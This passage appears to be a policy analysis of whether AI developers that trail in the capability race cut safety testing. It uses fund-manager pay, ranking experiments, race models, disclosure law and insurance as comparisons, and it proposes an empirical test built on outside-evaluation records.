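An AI company's board could do something similar by paying research managers a full bonus for a model that reaches an agreed capability level with its safety tests complete, and nothing extra for a more capable one. This would change the managers' motives but not the company's, because customers and investors would still pay more for the best model. Managers who own shares would still benefit from that.

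### Bonuses that go up but not down

US law lets a company that manages a mutual fund charge investors a performance fee only if the fee is symmetric, meaning that it falls when the fund trails its benchmark just as it rises when the fund beats it. The rule doesn't cover the pay of the individual managers who pick the shares. *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts*, by Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan, cites research finding that more than 79% of portfolio managers earn a bonus for beating a benchmark and pay no penalty for trailing it.

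A bonus like this rewards variance mostly when the fund is near its benchmark. Suppose a manager earns a fixed sum for each point by which the fund beats its benchmark. If the fund is level in June, with a standard deviation of five points for the rest of the year, the manager will earn a bonus for two points on average. Doubling the standard deviation raises that to four. If the fund is ten points behind or ahead, doubling the standard deviation adds only 0.8 points. Under a symmetric bonus, it would add nothing, wherever the fund stood in June.

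Lee and colleagues studied 3,265 US equity funds from 2000 to 2013. Managers whose funds were close to their benchmarks at mid-year increased their risk the most, especially when their contracts named a clear benchmark. Managers without performance pay did not shift their risk. Once the researchers accounted for distance from the benchmark, the motive to attract new investors no longer had a significant effect on risk. They estimate that the risks managers take to earn bonuses cost investors about $26 billion a year.

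This challenges the tournament theory because it suggests that contracts cause the gambling and that managers near a threshold gamble more than most of those well behind. Managers with extremely poor results were an exception and also took more risk. Lee and colleagues matched funds that had performance pay with similar funds that didn't, but matching can't fully correct for the possibility that companies that want bold managers are also the ones that offer such bonuses.

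Symmetric pay would solve only part of the problem for an AI developer. It removes the reward for variance, but a shortcut on safety mainly speeds up progress, and a manager whose pay rises and falls evenly with progress still gains from that.

### Pay that an accident can take away

A company can make its managers fear accidents by deferring part of their pay for several years, or by keeping the right to take back money it has already paid (a clawback). Regulators pushed banks towards both after the 2008 financial crisis, because traders had collected bonuses on deals that later lost money. In 2017, Wells Fargo's board took back about $75 million from two former executives after staff opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for.

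Suppose an AI research manager earns $1 million for every month of progress, and a shortcut saves a month but has a 10% chance of causing an accident. If an accident would cost the manager $5 million in deferred pay, the expected loss is $0.5 million, so the shortcut is still profitable. With $20 million at stake, the expected loss rises to $2 million and the shortcut is no longer worth taking. These amounts don't depend on the company's rank, so this kind of pay would restrain managers at leading and trailing companies equally. But if the chance of an accident were 1%, the manager would need to have more than $100 million at stake. Accidents may also take longer to appear than any board is willing to defer pay.

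Companies listed on American stock exchanges must already have a clawback policy, but it covers only pay that depended on financial results the company later corrected. It doesn't apply to shares that managers receive just for staying in their jobs, and a safety accident wouldn't trigger it.

At least in finance, having managers invest their own money may limit risk-taking better than a bonus does. Lee and colleagues found that managers who owned more of their own fund shifted risk significantly less. These managers lose the same percentage as their customers, but an AI executive who owns shares in the company loses money only when the company does, and the company's losses may be a small part of the harm to the public.

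### What AI executives' pay depends on

Anthropic's seven founders each own between 231 million and 244 million shares, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*. Dario Amodei's salary rose to $1.4 million in July. A one-dollar change in the share price changes the value of his stake by more than 160 times that salary.

Anthropic pays all seven founders the same, which removes rivalry among them. But the value of their shares still depends on how the company does against OpenAI and Google, so equal pay doesn't reduce the gap in rewards between winning and losing the AI race.

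The founders' pay is less lopsided than a fund manager's bonus because shares lose value as readily as they gain it. The stock options each founder can exercise, which pay off only above a set price, amount to less than 1% of the founder's stake. The founders come to own their newer stock awards in quarterly instalments as long as they stay at the company, and Gerut describes no condition tied to safety. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which may weaken the financial motive, though the pledges aren't legally binding.

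Elon Musk's awards at SpaceX, which bought xAI in early 2026, are much more convex. According to Gerut, SpaceX gave Musk 1.3 billion shares in two awards that depend on the company reaching certain market values. One award also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other requires data centres in space. An award that pays nothing until the company reaches a target gives its owner a reason to gamble when the company is just short of it, as fund managers do near their benchmarks.

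A financial threshold can affect a whole company too. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google, an investor in Anthropic and also a competitor, can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic could meet a revenue target without being first, so this is less like a tournament than a prize for the best model would be. But if Anthropic were about to miss a target narrowly, it would have an unusually strong reason to release something quickly.

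Anthropic also has a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elect most of its board, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic says the trustees hold no equity and don't share in profits. This is a sensible design, since Kirchler and colleagues found tentative evidence in their experiments that rank mattered less to professionals on a flat payment. But other voting rules limit the trust's power. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

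Executives with no financial stake may still care how their company ranks against competitors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Sam Altman received no shares in the new company. About a month later, he declared a "code red" over Google's Gemini 3.

Microsoft comes closest to paying executives for avoiding harm. In 2024, after Chinese hackers had broken into US officials' email accounts through its systems, it tied part of its senior executives' bonuses to progress on security. Computer security is easier to score than the safety of a frontier model, because a company can count unpatched systems and stolen passwords. Tying bonuses to the number of serious incidents would also give managers a reason not to report them.

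### Who gets named in a ranking

The experiments with finance professionals showed that rankings can make people take risks even when no money depends on the ranking. *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2019) used the same investment game to test whether it matters that other people learn who won or lost. In some groups, the experimenters announced at the start that they would publicly name the winner, or the loser, at the end. The study compared 864 students and 330 professionals, and took the groups without an announcement from the earlier research.

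Average investment in the risky asset, as a share of each student's money, was:

| What students saw during the game | Nobody named | Loser named | Winner named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own results | 74% | 83% | 92% |
| An anonymous ranking after each round | 78% | 90% | 104% |

Announcing a winner had a larger effect than announcing a loser, and the increase from 74% to 83% was not statistically significant. Students who knew that the group would hear the winner's name took more risk even if they never saw a ranking during the game. Publishing AI rankings once a year instead of after every release would therefore not remove the effect if someone still announced a winner at the end.

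Among professionals, however, an anonymous ranking was enough to make those who were behind take more risk, and naming a winner or loser didn't raise average investment further. Professionals invested about five percentage points more for each place lower in the ranking without an announcement, and four with one. Students showed a similar slope only when the experimenters were going to name someone. The results for professionals rule out an effect of naming the winner as large as the students' 26 points, but the groups were too small (84 people when the winner was named and 66 when the loser was) to rule out an effect of five points.

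Lindner and colleagues suggest that professionals care about rank for its own sake, perhaps because they have spent years in an industry full of league tables. If AI executives do too, making rankings less public would barely affect them, because they would still know where they stood. The employees, investors and journalists around them may be more like the students, in which case headlines about a new number one would encourage them to press the executives to take risks.

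### Exact places or broad bands

The top three AI companies' scores are so close that a testing company could reasonably call their best models tied. If nobody announced a new leader after a one-point improvement, a company would gain less by rushing a release to get that point.

Bands also create cutoffs, which can encourage those just below them to take more risk. Lee and colleagues mention a study by Kaniel and Parham of funds that had ranked near the *Wall Street Journal*'s "Category Kings" list. Those funds moved their returns further from those of similar funds to try to get onto the list. Weightlifters took their largest risks just outside the medals for much the same reason. An AI index that divided models into "frontier" and "near-frontier" would give developers in the middle of each band less reason to hurry, but developers just below the cutoff more. Publishing every score with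 its margin of error avoids this because the margins of neighbouring models overlap and no single point separates them, though it would be less convenient for buyers who want a simple answer.

No testing company can make the other ones follow its format, though, and websites and developers themselves will turn published scores into a list.

### Safety as a second contest

A safety ranking gives a company another way to stand out. A developer that ranks third in capability might find it easier to become first in safety than to overtake two rivals, and customers or job applicants might reward it for doing so.

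If a ranking recognises only the safest developer, a company with the worst practices has little chance of winning and may ignore it, like followers who give up in a patent race. The Future of Life Institute's letter grades avoid this because every company could earn an A, and a company at the bottom still has a reason to move from a D to a C.

Companies can game safety scores, however, just as Meta gamed a capability ranking with a specially tuned model. If graders mainly read published documents, the easiest way to raise a grade is to write better documents. If they check whether a company follows its own safety framework, a company can score well by writing an undemanding one. Tests that outsiders run without notice on the product that customers use are harder to game, but they can't cover how a company monitors its unreleased models. A company hurrying to catch up in capability would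 probably cut the work that doesn't count towards its grade, so its conduct might get worse while its score stayed the same.

### When it helps to reveal rivals' capabilities

A developer that learns exactly how capable its rivals are may take more safety risk or less, depending on what it learns. Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races in which contestants know only their own capability with races in which everyone's is public. Their model resembles that of Armstrong and colleagues, except that the better performer doesn't always win. It wins more often when m, the decisiveness of the race, is higher. A contestant whose performance is 0.25 better than its rival's wins 62% of the time if m is 2, 73% if m is 4 and 92% if m is 10.

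We can calculate from the model's rules how dangerous the race is when two contestants know each other's capability. The calculation assumes that losing is as bad as a disaster. A capability gap of 1 equals the performance a contestant would gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Gap in capability | Chance of disaster, m = 2 | m = 4 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 39% | 58% |
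| 1 | 8% | 15% | 18% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.5% | Below 0.1% |

When a small lead is worth a lot, contestants abandon most of their precautions if they learn that they are level, but have little reason to if they learn that they are far apart. When a small lead is worth little, tied contestants are careful, and all the remaining danger comes from a contestant that is behind, which cuts corners and occasionally wins.

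Contestants who don't know how far ahead or behind they are have to choose a level of safety that suits the average rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race is less risky when information is public than when it is private, except when even a small lead nearly guarantees a win. Armstrong and colleagues had earlier found the opposite in most cases, using a model in which the best performer always wins.

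Fear of a rival's hidden progress can do as much damage as a close race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which went ahead partly because the US government didn't know how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." American AI companies could make the same mistake if they overestimate unreleased Chinese models.

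Public information mostly confirms that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close together, which is the more dangerous situation if the race is decisive. It is less clear whether the race is that decisive. If first place keeps changing hands and the companies in second and third place can still sell their models, the race is not very decisive and publishing capabilities does little harm. But if managers come to believe that the next lead will be permanent, the same rankings would push them to cut corners.

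### Hidden progress and outside evaluators

Disclosure can also show whether a rival is keeping its word. Fudenberg and Koh extended their model of racing and pacing to cover companies whose progress stays hidden until they release an AI model. In this version, a company that secretly races while its rival paces gains ground until the rival finds out and starts racing too. The rival can't close that lead, so longer delays before release increase the incentive to cheat.

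The length of the delay matters only at intermediate levels of danger, between 0.5 and 1 in their earlier example. Below that range, the companies can't keep pacing however short the delay is, and above it they can keep pacing with any delay. Within the range, the longest delay that still allows pacing rises with the danger. If the hazard above the safety threshold is constant, the formula gives a maximum delay of 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9, measured in the time a company at full speed needs to gain one unit of capability. So a delay that would be harmless in a very dangerous race could break an agreement in a moderately dangerous one. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every level of danger, so openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

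Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research, as Anthropic has agreed to do. For this to work, the evaluators would have to tell the other companies promptly what they had seen. A report that comes out months later, or that the company edits first, would leave most of the delay in place.

The results of these two models seem to conflict, but an evaluator could act on both by announcing whether each company was within an agreed limit without revealing how capable its AI systems were. Rivals would then know that nobody was cheating without learning that one of them was a month behind.

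### What the law requires developers to disclose

Most current laws concern safety practices. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on their risk assessments by the day they release a new frontier model. In 2025, Google and xAI published safety documents after releasing their models, which this rule would prohibit. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

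New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model. Developers must also tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a threshold of 10^25 computing operations. This notice may come well before the model's release.

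SB 53 lets each company write its own framework and change it later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that falls behind can therefore legally loosen its rules, but it has to do so publicly. The revenue threshold exempts a trailing startup from most of the duties, even if its model is nearly as capable as the leader's. Information about unreleased models goes to governments in confidence, so it doesn't help competitors trust one another.

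Disclosing safety practices could also backfire, since people in the experiments tended to copy rivals who took risks. A law that shows every developer how little testing its competitors do may lead careful companies to test less. Disclosure could equally reassure a company that wrongly suspected its competitors of cutting corners.

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so the fine equals about eight minutes of its revenue. A developer that could gain even a day by publishing late would lose almost nothing by paying the fine. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for a large provider of general-purpose models is 3% of annual worldwide revenue, or about 11 days' worth.

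### A minimum standard for everyone

A common standard removes a shortcut instead of making it less rewarding, as the other measures do. In the earlier example of a shortcut with a 10% chance of an accident, two tied developers would each take it. If both do, neither gains on the other, and each wins 49.5% of the time instead of 50%. The public then faces a 19% chance of at least one accident. Both developers would be slightly better off under a rule banning the shortcut.

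A developer one step behind would not welcome the ban, since the shortcut improves its chance of winning. The ban is therefore most valuable where companies are least likely to accept it voluntarily. Companies could still gamble on untried research methods, which might help a trailing developer catch up without endangering anyone.

Relative to revenue, standards cost the most for companies that are behind. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is a small share of Anthropic's revenue but half the revenue of a startup that makes $100 million. Some startups would leave the frontier, which would reduce the number of companies that can cause an accident but also protect the leaders from competition. Requirements that scale with a model's capability would spare startups with weaker models, but startups close to the frontier would still have to pay.

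The industry moves so fast that a standard can also become out of date within months. Developers would then spend their safety budgets on tests that no longer detect the main danger, and the companies under the most pressure would have the least money left for anything else.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability imposes a fixed loss on a developer that causes an accident. In the two-developer model, such a loss reduced risk-taking much more for developers far behind than for the leader, so liability is a natural way to discourage such developers from taking risks, provided that they can pay.

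Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists reasons why the threat of a lawsuit may not make companies careful enough. A company fighting to survive may care little about a lawsuit years away, and one that expects a government rescue may not worry at all. Founders may also be overconfident.

Compulsory insurance could correct some of this by making companies pay for risk in advance. Suppose every frontier developer needs $10 billion of cover against a catastrophe. An insurer that puts the chance of a claim at 1% a year would charge at least $100 million, and one that puts it at 5% would charge at least $500 million. If a trailing developer cut its testing and the insurer's estimate rose from 1% to 5%, its premium would rise by about $400 million that year, however little it had to lose later. Insurers can also inspect a company, make it bear part of any loss, or refuse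 to cover it.

Insurance can make companies less careful, because they have less to fear from an accident. Trout notes that insurers have sometimes charged too little for risk to win customers, or let clients treat safety as a box-ticking exercise. An insurer in a price war has much the same problem as a developer in a race. Trout therefore recommends requiring cover only for catastrophes, from a single specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own together. Individual developers couldn't meet the requirement by setting up their own insurers. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so the proposal deserves some scepticism, although that company did not fund the research.

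Owners of American nuclear reactors already share the cost of large accidents. If an accident at one reactor costs more than its own insurance covers, every owner has to contribute, up to a limit, so each has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. A similar rule for AI would give the leader a stake in a trailing developer's safety, and might persuade the leader to share its safeguards.

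The hardest part would be pricing accidents that have never happened. The insurer could drive out small developers by charging too much, or subsidise recklessness by charging too little.

Liability can also discourage disclosure. A developer that records a near miss creates evidence for a future lawsuit, so it has a reason to test less or write less down. Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. A law on AI incidents could similarly protect companies that report near misses, while still making them pay for any harm they cause.

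## How the claim could be tested

To test whether fund managers who fall behind take more risk, economists ranked funds in June and measured how much each fund's risk had changed by December. A similar test for AI developers needs measures of how far behind and how careful each developer was, and a date on which to rank them.

### Measuring the gap

The explanatory variable should be the capability gap before a release, because managers decide how long to test a model while they are still behind. By release day, the new model may have closed the gap. Researchers could take the developer's best public model 30 days before each release and compare its score with that of the best rival model. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis both publish scores, so anyone could check the calculation. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-point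 gap is about six months of progress.

Developers can distort this measure by tuning models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI has some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make some trailing developers look closer to the leaders than they are.

### Seven signs of care

| Outcome | Who holds the data | Public? | How a developer could game it |
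|---|---|---|---|
| Days of outside testing | Developer and evaluators | Partly, in system cards | Hand over an early version, or allow only limited access |
| Time from finished model to release | Developer | Rarely | Choose a convenient date for "finished" |
| Late or missing system card | Anyone | Yes | Publish a thin card on time, or call the model experimental |
| Share of promised evaluations done | Developer | Partly | Promise less, or promise vaguely |
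| Loosening of the safety framework | Anyone who keeps old versions | Yes | Move promises to another document, or blur their wording |
| Internal use before testing | Developer, some evaluators | Rarely | Call the use a trial |
| Incidents after release | Developer, regulators, victims | Partly | Monitor less, or class incidents as minor |

A researcher who tested each of the seven outcomes at the usual 5% level would have a 30% chance of at least one false positive if the outcomes were independent and none had changed. The researcher should therefore name one main outcome before collecting data. The number of days of outside testing is the best candidate, since managers can change it within weeks and evaluators keep their own records.

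The public records are limited, though. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, used Claude to search company documents and found usable dates for only 13 releases between March 2023 and April 2026, 12 of them from OpenAI and Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had a version of GPT-4.5 for seven days. It received GPT-5 four weeks before release and worked on it for three weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the experiments would have taken too long. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of this kind.

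Sources can differ on the length of the same test. OpenAI's system card for o3 gives METR's work as 15 days, while METR's report gives it as three weeks, which may be the same period with weekends included. Longer testing also doesn't always mean more care. Every Anthropic model on the list had about a week of outside testing or less, yet experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same safety grade in December 2025. The depth of access matters too, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) asks companies about it as well as the longest testing period they allowed.

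The time between finishing a model and releasing it is easier to manipulate. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, modelled firms that must wait a fixed period after declaring a model finished and can't improve it while they wait. These firms respond by declaring the model finished earlier and releasing a less developed one on the same date as before. A developer that wanted to look careful could do the same even if no regulator required the wait.

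System cards have clear dates. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an update to those models, is dated October 7. But California's rule against late reports now limits how much the timing of these cards can vary. A system card with the right contents satisfies this rule, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). If few cards are late, researchers will have to compare their contents.

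To measure broken promises, researchers need a list of promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). One framework scored 0% for its method of modelling risk because it didn't describe one. A company can't break a promise about a method it never described, so a study that counted only broken promises would favour vague frameworks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) avoids this problem by judging companies against the same set of promises.

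### What the framework data already show

Researchers already have good data on safety frameworks. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every version that 12 developers had published and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions, using language models to help judge whether each had become stronger or weaker, moved to another document, or disappeared. About three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them.

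Zhu's counts also allow a rough comparison by rank. That share was 89% in revisions by Anthropic and OpenAI, and 61% in those by the other five developers with more than one version. At face value, the companies usually near the front loosened their frameworks most, which is the opposite of what the gambling argument predicts. However, Anthropic's first framework contained more commitments than any other in the set, so it had more room to loosen.

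Anyone who extends this work should compare the documents directly, because the developers' summaries did not identify 64% of the material changes and were more likely to leave out a weakening than a strengthening. Developers also replaced nine files without giving them a new version number. The main limitation of Zhu's study is that no other person coded the changes independently, although other language models mostly agreed on their direction.

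### The same developer before and after a rival overtakes it

The date a rival's release overtakes a developer can separate "before" from "after", as June does in the fund studies. Researchers would compare the safety risk the developer took in its earlier releases with the risk it took in the first release it began testing after that date. They would make the same comparison for developers whose rank did not change, and subtract that change from the overtaken developer's.

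Suppose outside testing falls from 15 days to nine at developers that a rival has overtaken, and from 14 to 11 at the others. Testing falls by six days at the overtaken developers and by three at the others, so the estimated effect of being overtaken is three fewer days of testing.

A rival's release is a better starting point than a drop in the developer's own score, because the developer doesn't choose when the release happens. The researcher must still check that testing began after the release. For example, METR spent three weeks testing GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 and two testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, the month in which Gemini 3 Pro overtook OpenAI's models. The shorter test isn't evidence that OpenAI was responding to being overtaken, because METR delivered its preliminary findings on November 14, four days before Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

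If competition leads all developers to shorten testing, the three-day drop in testing time among the other developers will include that effect, and subtracting the drop will hide it. A study should therefore report the change in each group. It would also need to rule out other causes of an industry-wide drop, such as faster automated tests, perhaps by checking whether testing gets shorter when more developers are close to the front.

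Copying also complicates the test, because people in the race run by Fernández Domingos and Han tended to copy their rivals. If a rival tests a model for only two days and takes first place, the developer it overtakes may hurry because it lost its lead or because it saw the rival skimp on testing without consequences. Recording how long the rival tested its model would help separate these motives.

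### What each position predicts

| Position | Developer far behind | Developer close behind | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing developers gamble | Cuts testing most | Cuts testing somewhat | Changes little, and tests more as its lead grows |
| Trailing developers hold back | Changes little, or leaves the frontier | May cut testing, if it still has a good chance of winning | Tests more as its lead grows |
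| Competition presses on everyone | Cuts testing about as much as the others | Cuts testing about as much as the others | Cuts testing when rivals are close |

Developers far behind offer the best test of whether trailing companies gamble or hold back. To distinguish gambling from general competitive pressure, researchers need to study leaders with a long lead, because the theory of gambling also predicts that the leader takes risks when three contestants are nearly level. The race is close in late 2026, so the current market is a poor test for distinguishing gambling from general pressure.

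Qi's model predicts instead that when one firm develops faster than the other, only the faster one rushes to release. The first firm to release gets a larger share of the market, so firms release early to beat each other. In one example where the first firm gets 70%, two equal firms release after 0.38 units of time, while a firm with no rival would wait 2.40. Once a faster firm has released, the slower one can no longer be first, so it takes as long as it would have taken alone. Evidence that leaders test less than trailing developers would fit this model better than any of the three positions.

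### Less testing is not always less care

Most frameworks require more safeguards for more capable models, so a trailing developer may test less because its model is less capable. Comparisons over time have the same problem. OpenAI described its safeguard testing for GPT-5.6 as more intensive than for any earlier release, but we would expect that for a stronger model whatever the company's rank.

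Small variants of a model can also skew average testing time. Zhu notes that OpenAI's framework ordinarily requires no extra safeguards for a model derived from one below its "High" danger threshold. If a company released many such variants after falling behind, its average testing time would drop even if it were just as careful. Researchers should therefore count a family of models as one release.

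Researchers could compare the testing a developer did with the testing its framework required. They should use the framework that was in force before a rival overtook the developer, since a developer that loosens its rules can then follow them perfectly.

Another way to test the claim is to compare models of equal capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a level that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier, so a study could compare how each company tested its model at that level. However, a second model of equal ability may add less danger than the first did. Google DeepMind's framework has let the company take this into account since version 3.0, according to Zhu. Comparing matched models would show whether trailing developers test less, but people would still disagree about whether that is justified.

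### Ranks are uncertain, and so is normal behaviour

Epoch AI put Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with a 90% confidence interval from 142.6 to 147.3. At 14 points a year, that interval is as wide as four months of progress, and no model since GPT-4 has led for that long. It overlaps the intervals for o1, which Gemini overtook, and o3, which overtook Gemini about two weeks later.

Changes to the tests add more error. When Artificial Analysis (2026) made a minor update to its index in August, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points even though the model had not changed. The best Anthropic and OpenAI models are only three points apart on the current version of the index.

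If researchers misclassify some developers as overtaken, a real effect will look smaller than it is. They could count only cases where the two models' confidence intervals don't overlap, but that would leave fewer cases to study.

Testing times also vary by chance, which can create a false effect like the sorting bias in fund studies. Suppose a developer usually tests for 15 days but spends 20 on one model because of a difficult result. The longer test gives rivals more time to overtake the developer. When it returns to 15 days for its next model, it seems to have cut testing because it fell behind.

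Karoui and Meier found that including each fund's first-half volatility in the regression removed most of the bias. The equivalent for AI developers is to include the length of each developer's earlier tests, preferably averaged over several releases.

### Releases that bunch together

Qi points out that four companies released frontier models between November 12 and 24, 2025. In July 2026, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). When releases cluster like this, a company may lose its place and regain it within days, so there is no clear period before and after it falls behind. The safest approach is to treat each cluster as one event, which shrinks the sample further.

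Governments also change the dates. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved organisations, and that it had already forced Anthropic to suspend two models. In September, the White House asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American officials had checked them. Anthropic did not share its Mythos model with the UK institute, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). The British government announced in October that its early access would continue.

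Anyone who ignored these events could conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic had suddenly become more patient about releases in June and less willing to accept outside testing in September. Researchers should mark the affected releases in advance and check whether excluding them changes the results.

### How many releases a test needs

With n releases in each of two groups, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level is about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations. With 24 releases in each group, that is about 0.8 standard deviations.

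Suppose outside testing lasts 14 days on average, with a standard deviation of seven days (both numbers are invented). A study of 48 releases could reliably detect only differences of almost six days or more. But the largest differences among fund managers were about a tenth of average risk. A difference of that proportion in testing time would be 1.4 days, and detecting it would take about 390 releases in each group. Free Systems' *Model Cards* compares 28 system cards from nine developers, published over 18 months. At that pace, collecting enough releases for both groups would take more than 40 years.

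These figures assume that every release is independent, but releases by the same company resemble each other because the same people and habits produce them. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 16 of the 28 cards. If each group of 24 releases came from four developers with six releases each, and releases by one developer had a correlation of 0.3, each group would provide about as much information as ten independent releases. The smallest detectable difference would then rise to 1.3 standard deviations, or nine days. Comparing each developer with itself removes the effect of its permanent habits, but not of a change that affects several releases in a row, such as a new head of safety.

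With so few companies, ordinary significance tests exaggerate how certain the results are. Zhu had the same problem when comparing two kinds of published summary across eight revisions, three of one kind and five of the other. Zhu tried all 56 ways of assigning the labels and counted how many gave a difference at least as large as the real one. If this method is applied to AI developers, their small number limits how low the p-value can be. If rivals overtook three of eight developers, the lowest possible p-value is 1/56, or 0.018. If they overtook two of six, there are only 15 possible assignments and the lowest possible p-value is 0.067, so no effect, however large, could be significant at the 5% level.

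A study that finds no effect would therefore provide little evidence about whether trailing developers take more risk. More precise data would help more than waiting for new releases. If better records halved the standard deviation in the example to 3.5 days, a study with 24 releases in each group could detect a difference of about three days.

### The records that would help most

The most useful records are the evaluators' logs. METR, Apollo and the British and American government institutes presumably know when they received each version of a model, how much access they had and when it ended. They also know which versions they tested, so a researcher could check how far those differed from the released model. Evaluators wrote these records at the time and hold them for several rival developers, so no single developer could rewrite them. An evaluator could also run the analysis itself and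 release only the results, without publishing its logs.

The largest gap in the evidence is companies' internal use of their models. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves. A developer that falls behind might use such a model before testing it, and outsiders would see nothing until the next release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Repeating the pilot every quarter, and recording when each company first used each model, would allow comparisons between companies at the same time and within each company over time.

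California already collects some of the relevant data. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The law exempts these summaries and developers' incident reports from public records requests, according to Plural Policy. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly report on incidents, but it will remove the companies' names and combine the numbers, so nobody will be able to use the report to match incidents to developers' positions in the race. The state could solve this by reporting whether each developer was leading, close or far behind when the incident happened. With so few companies, though, even those labels might identify some of them.

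Developers could also publish better data without waiting for a law. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose in *Who Can Say No?* that developers publish two "clocks", one for how long they took to build a model and one for how long they took to check it. The checking clock would supply most of the data this test needs, if the company defined in advance what counts as finished.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to count the decisions that changed after someone inside challenged them. If that count fell after a rival took the lead while the number of challenges stayed the same, it would suggest that managers were listening less to warnings, which testing times alone can't show. A company could inflate the count with trivial objections, so an outside supervisor would need to read the records behind it.
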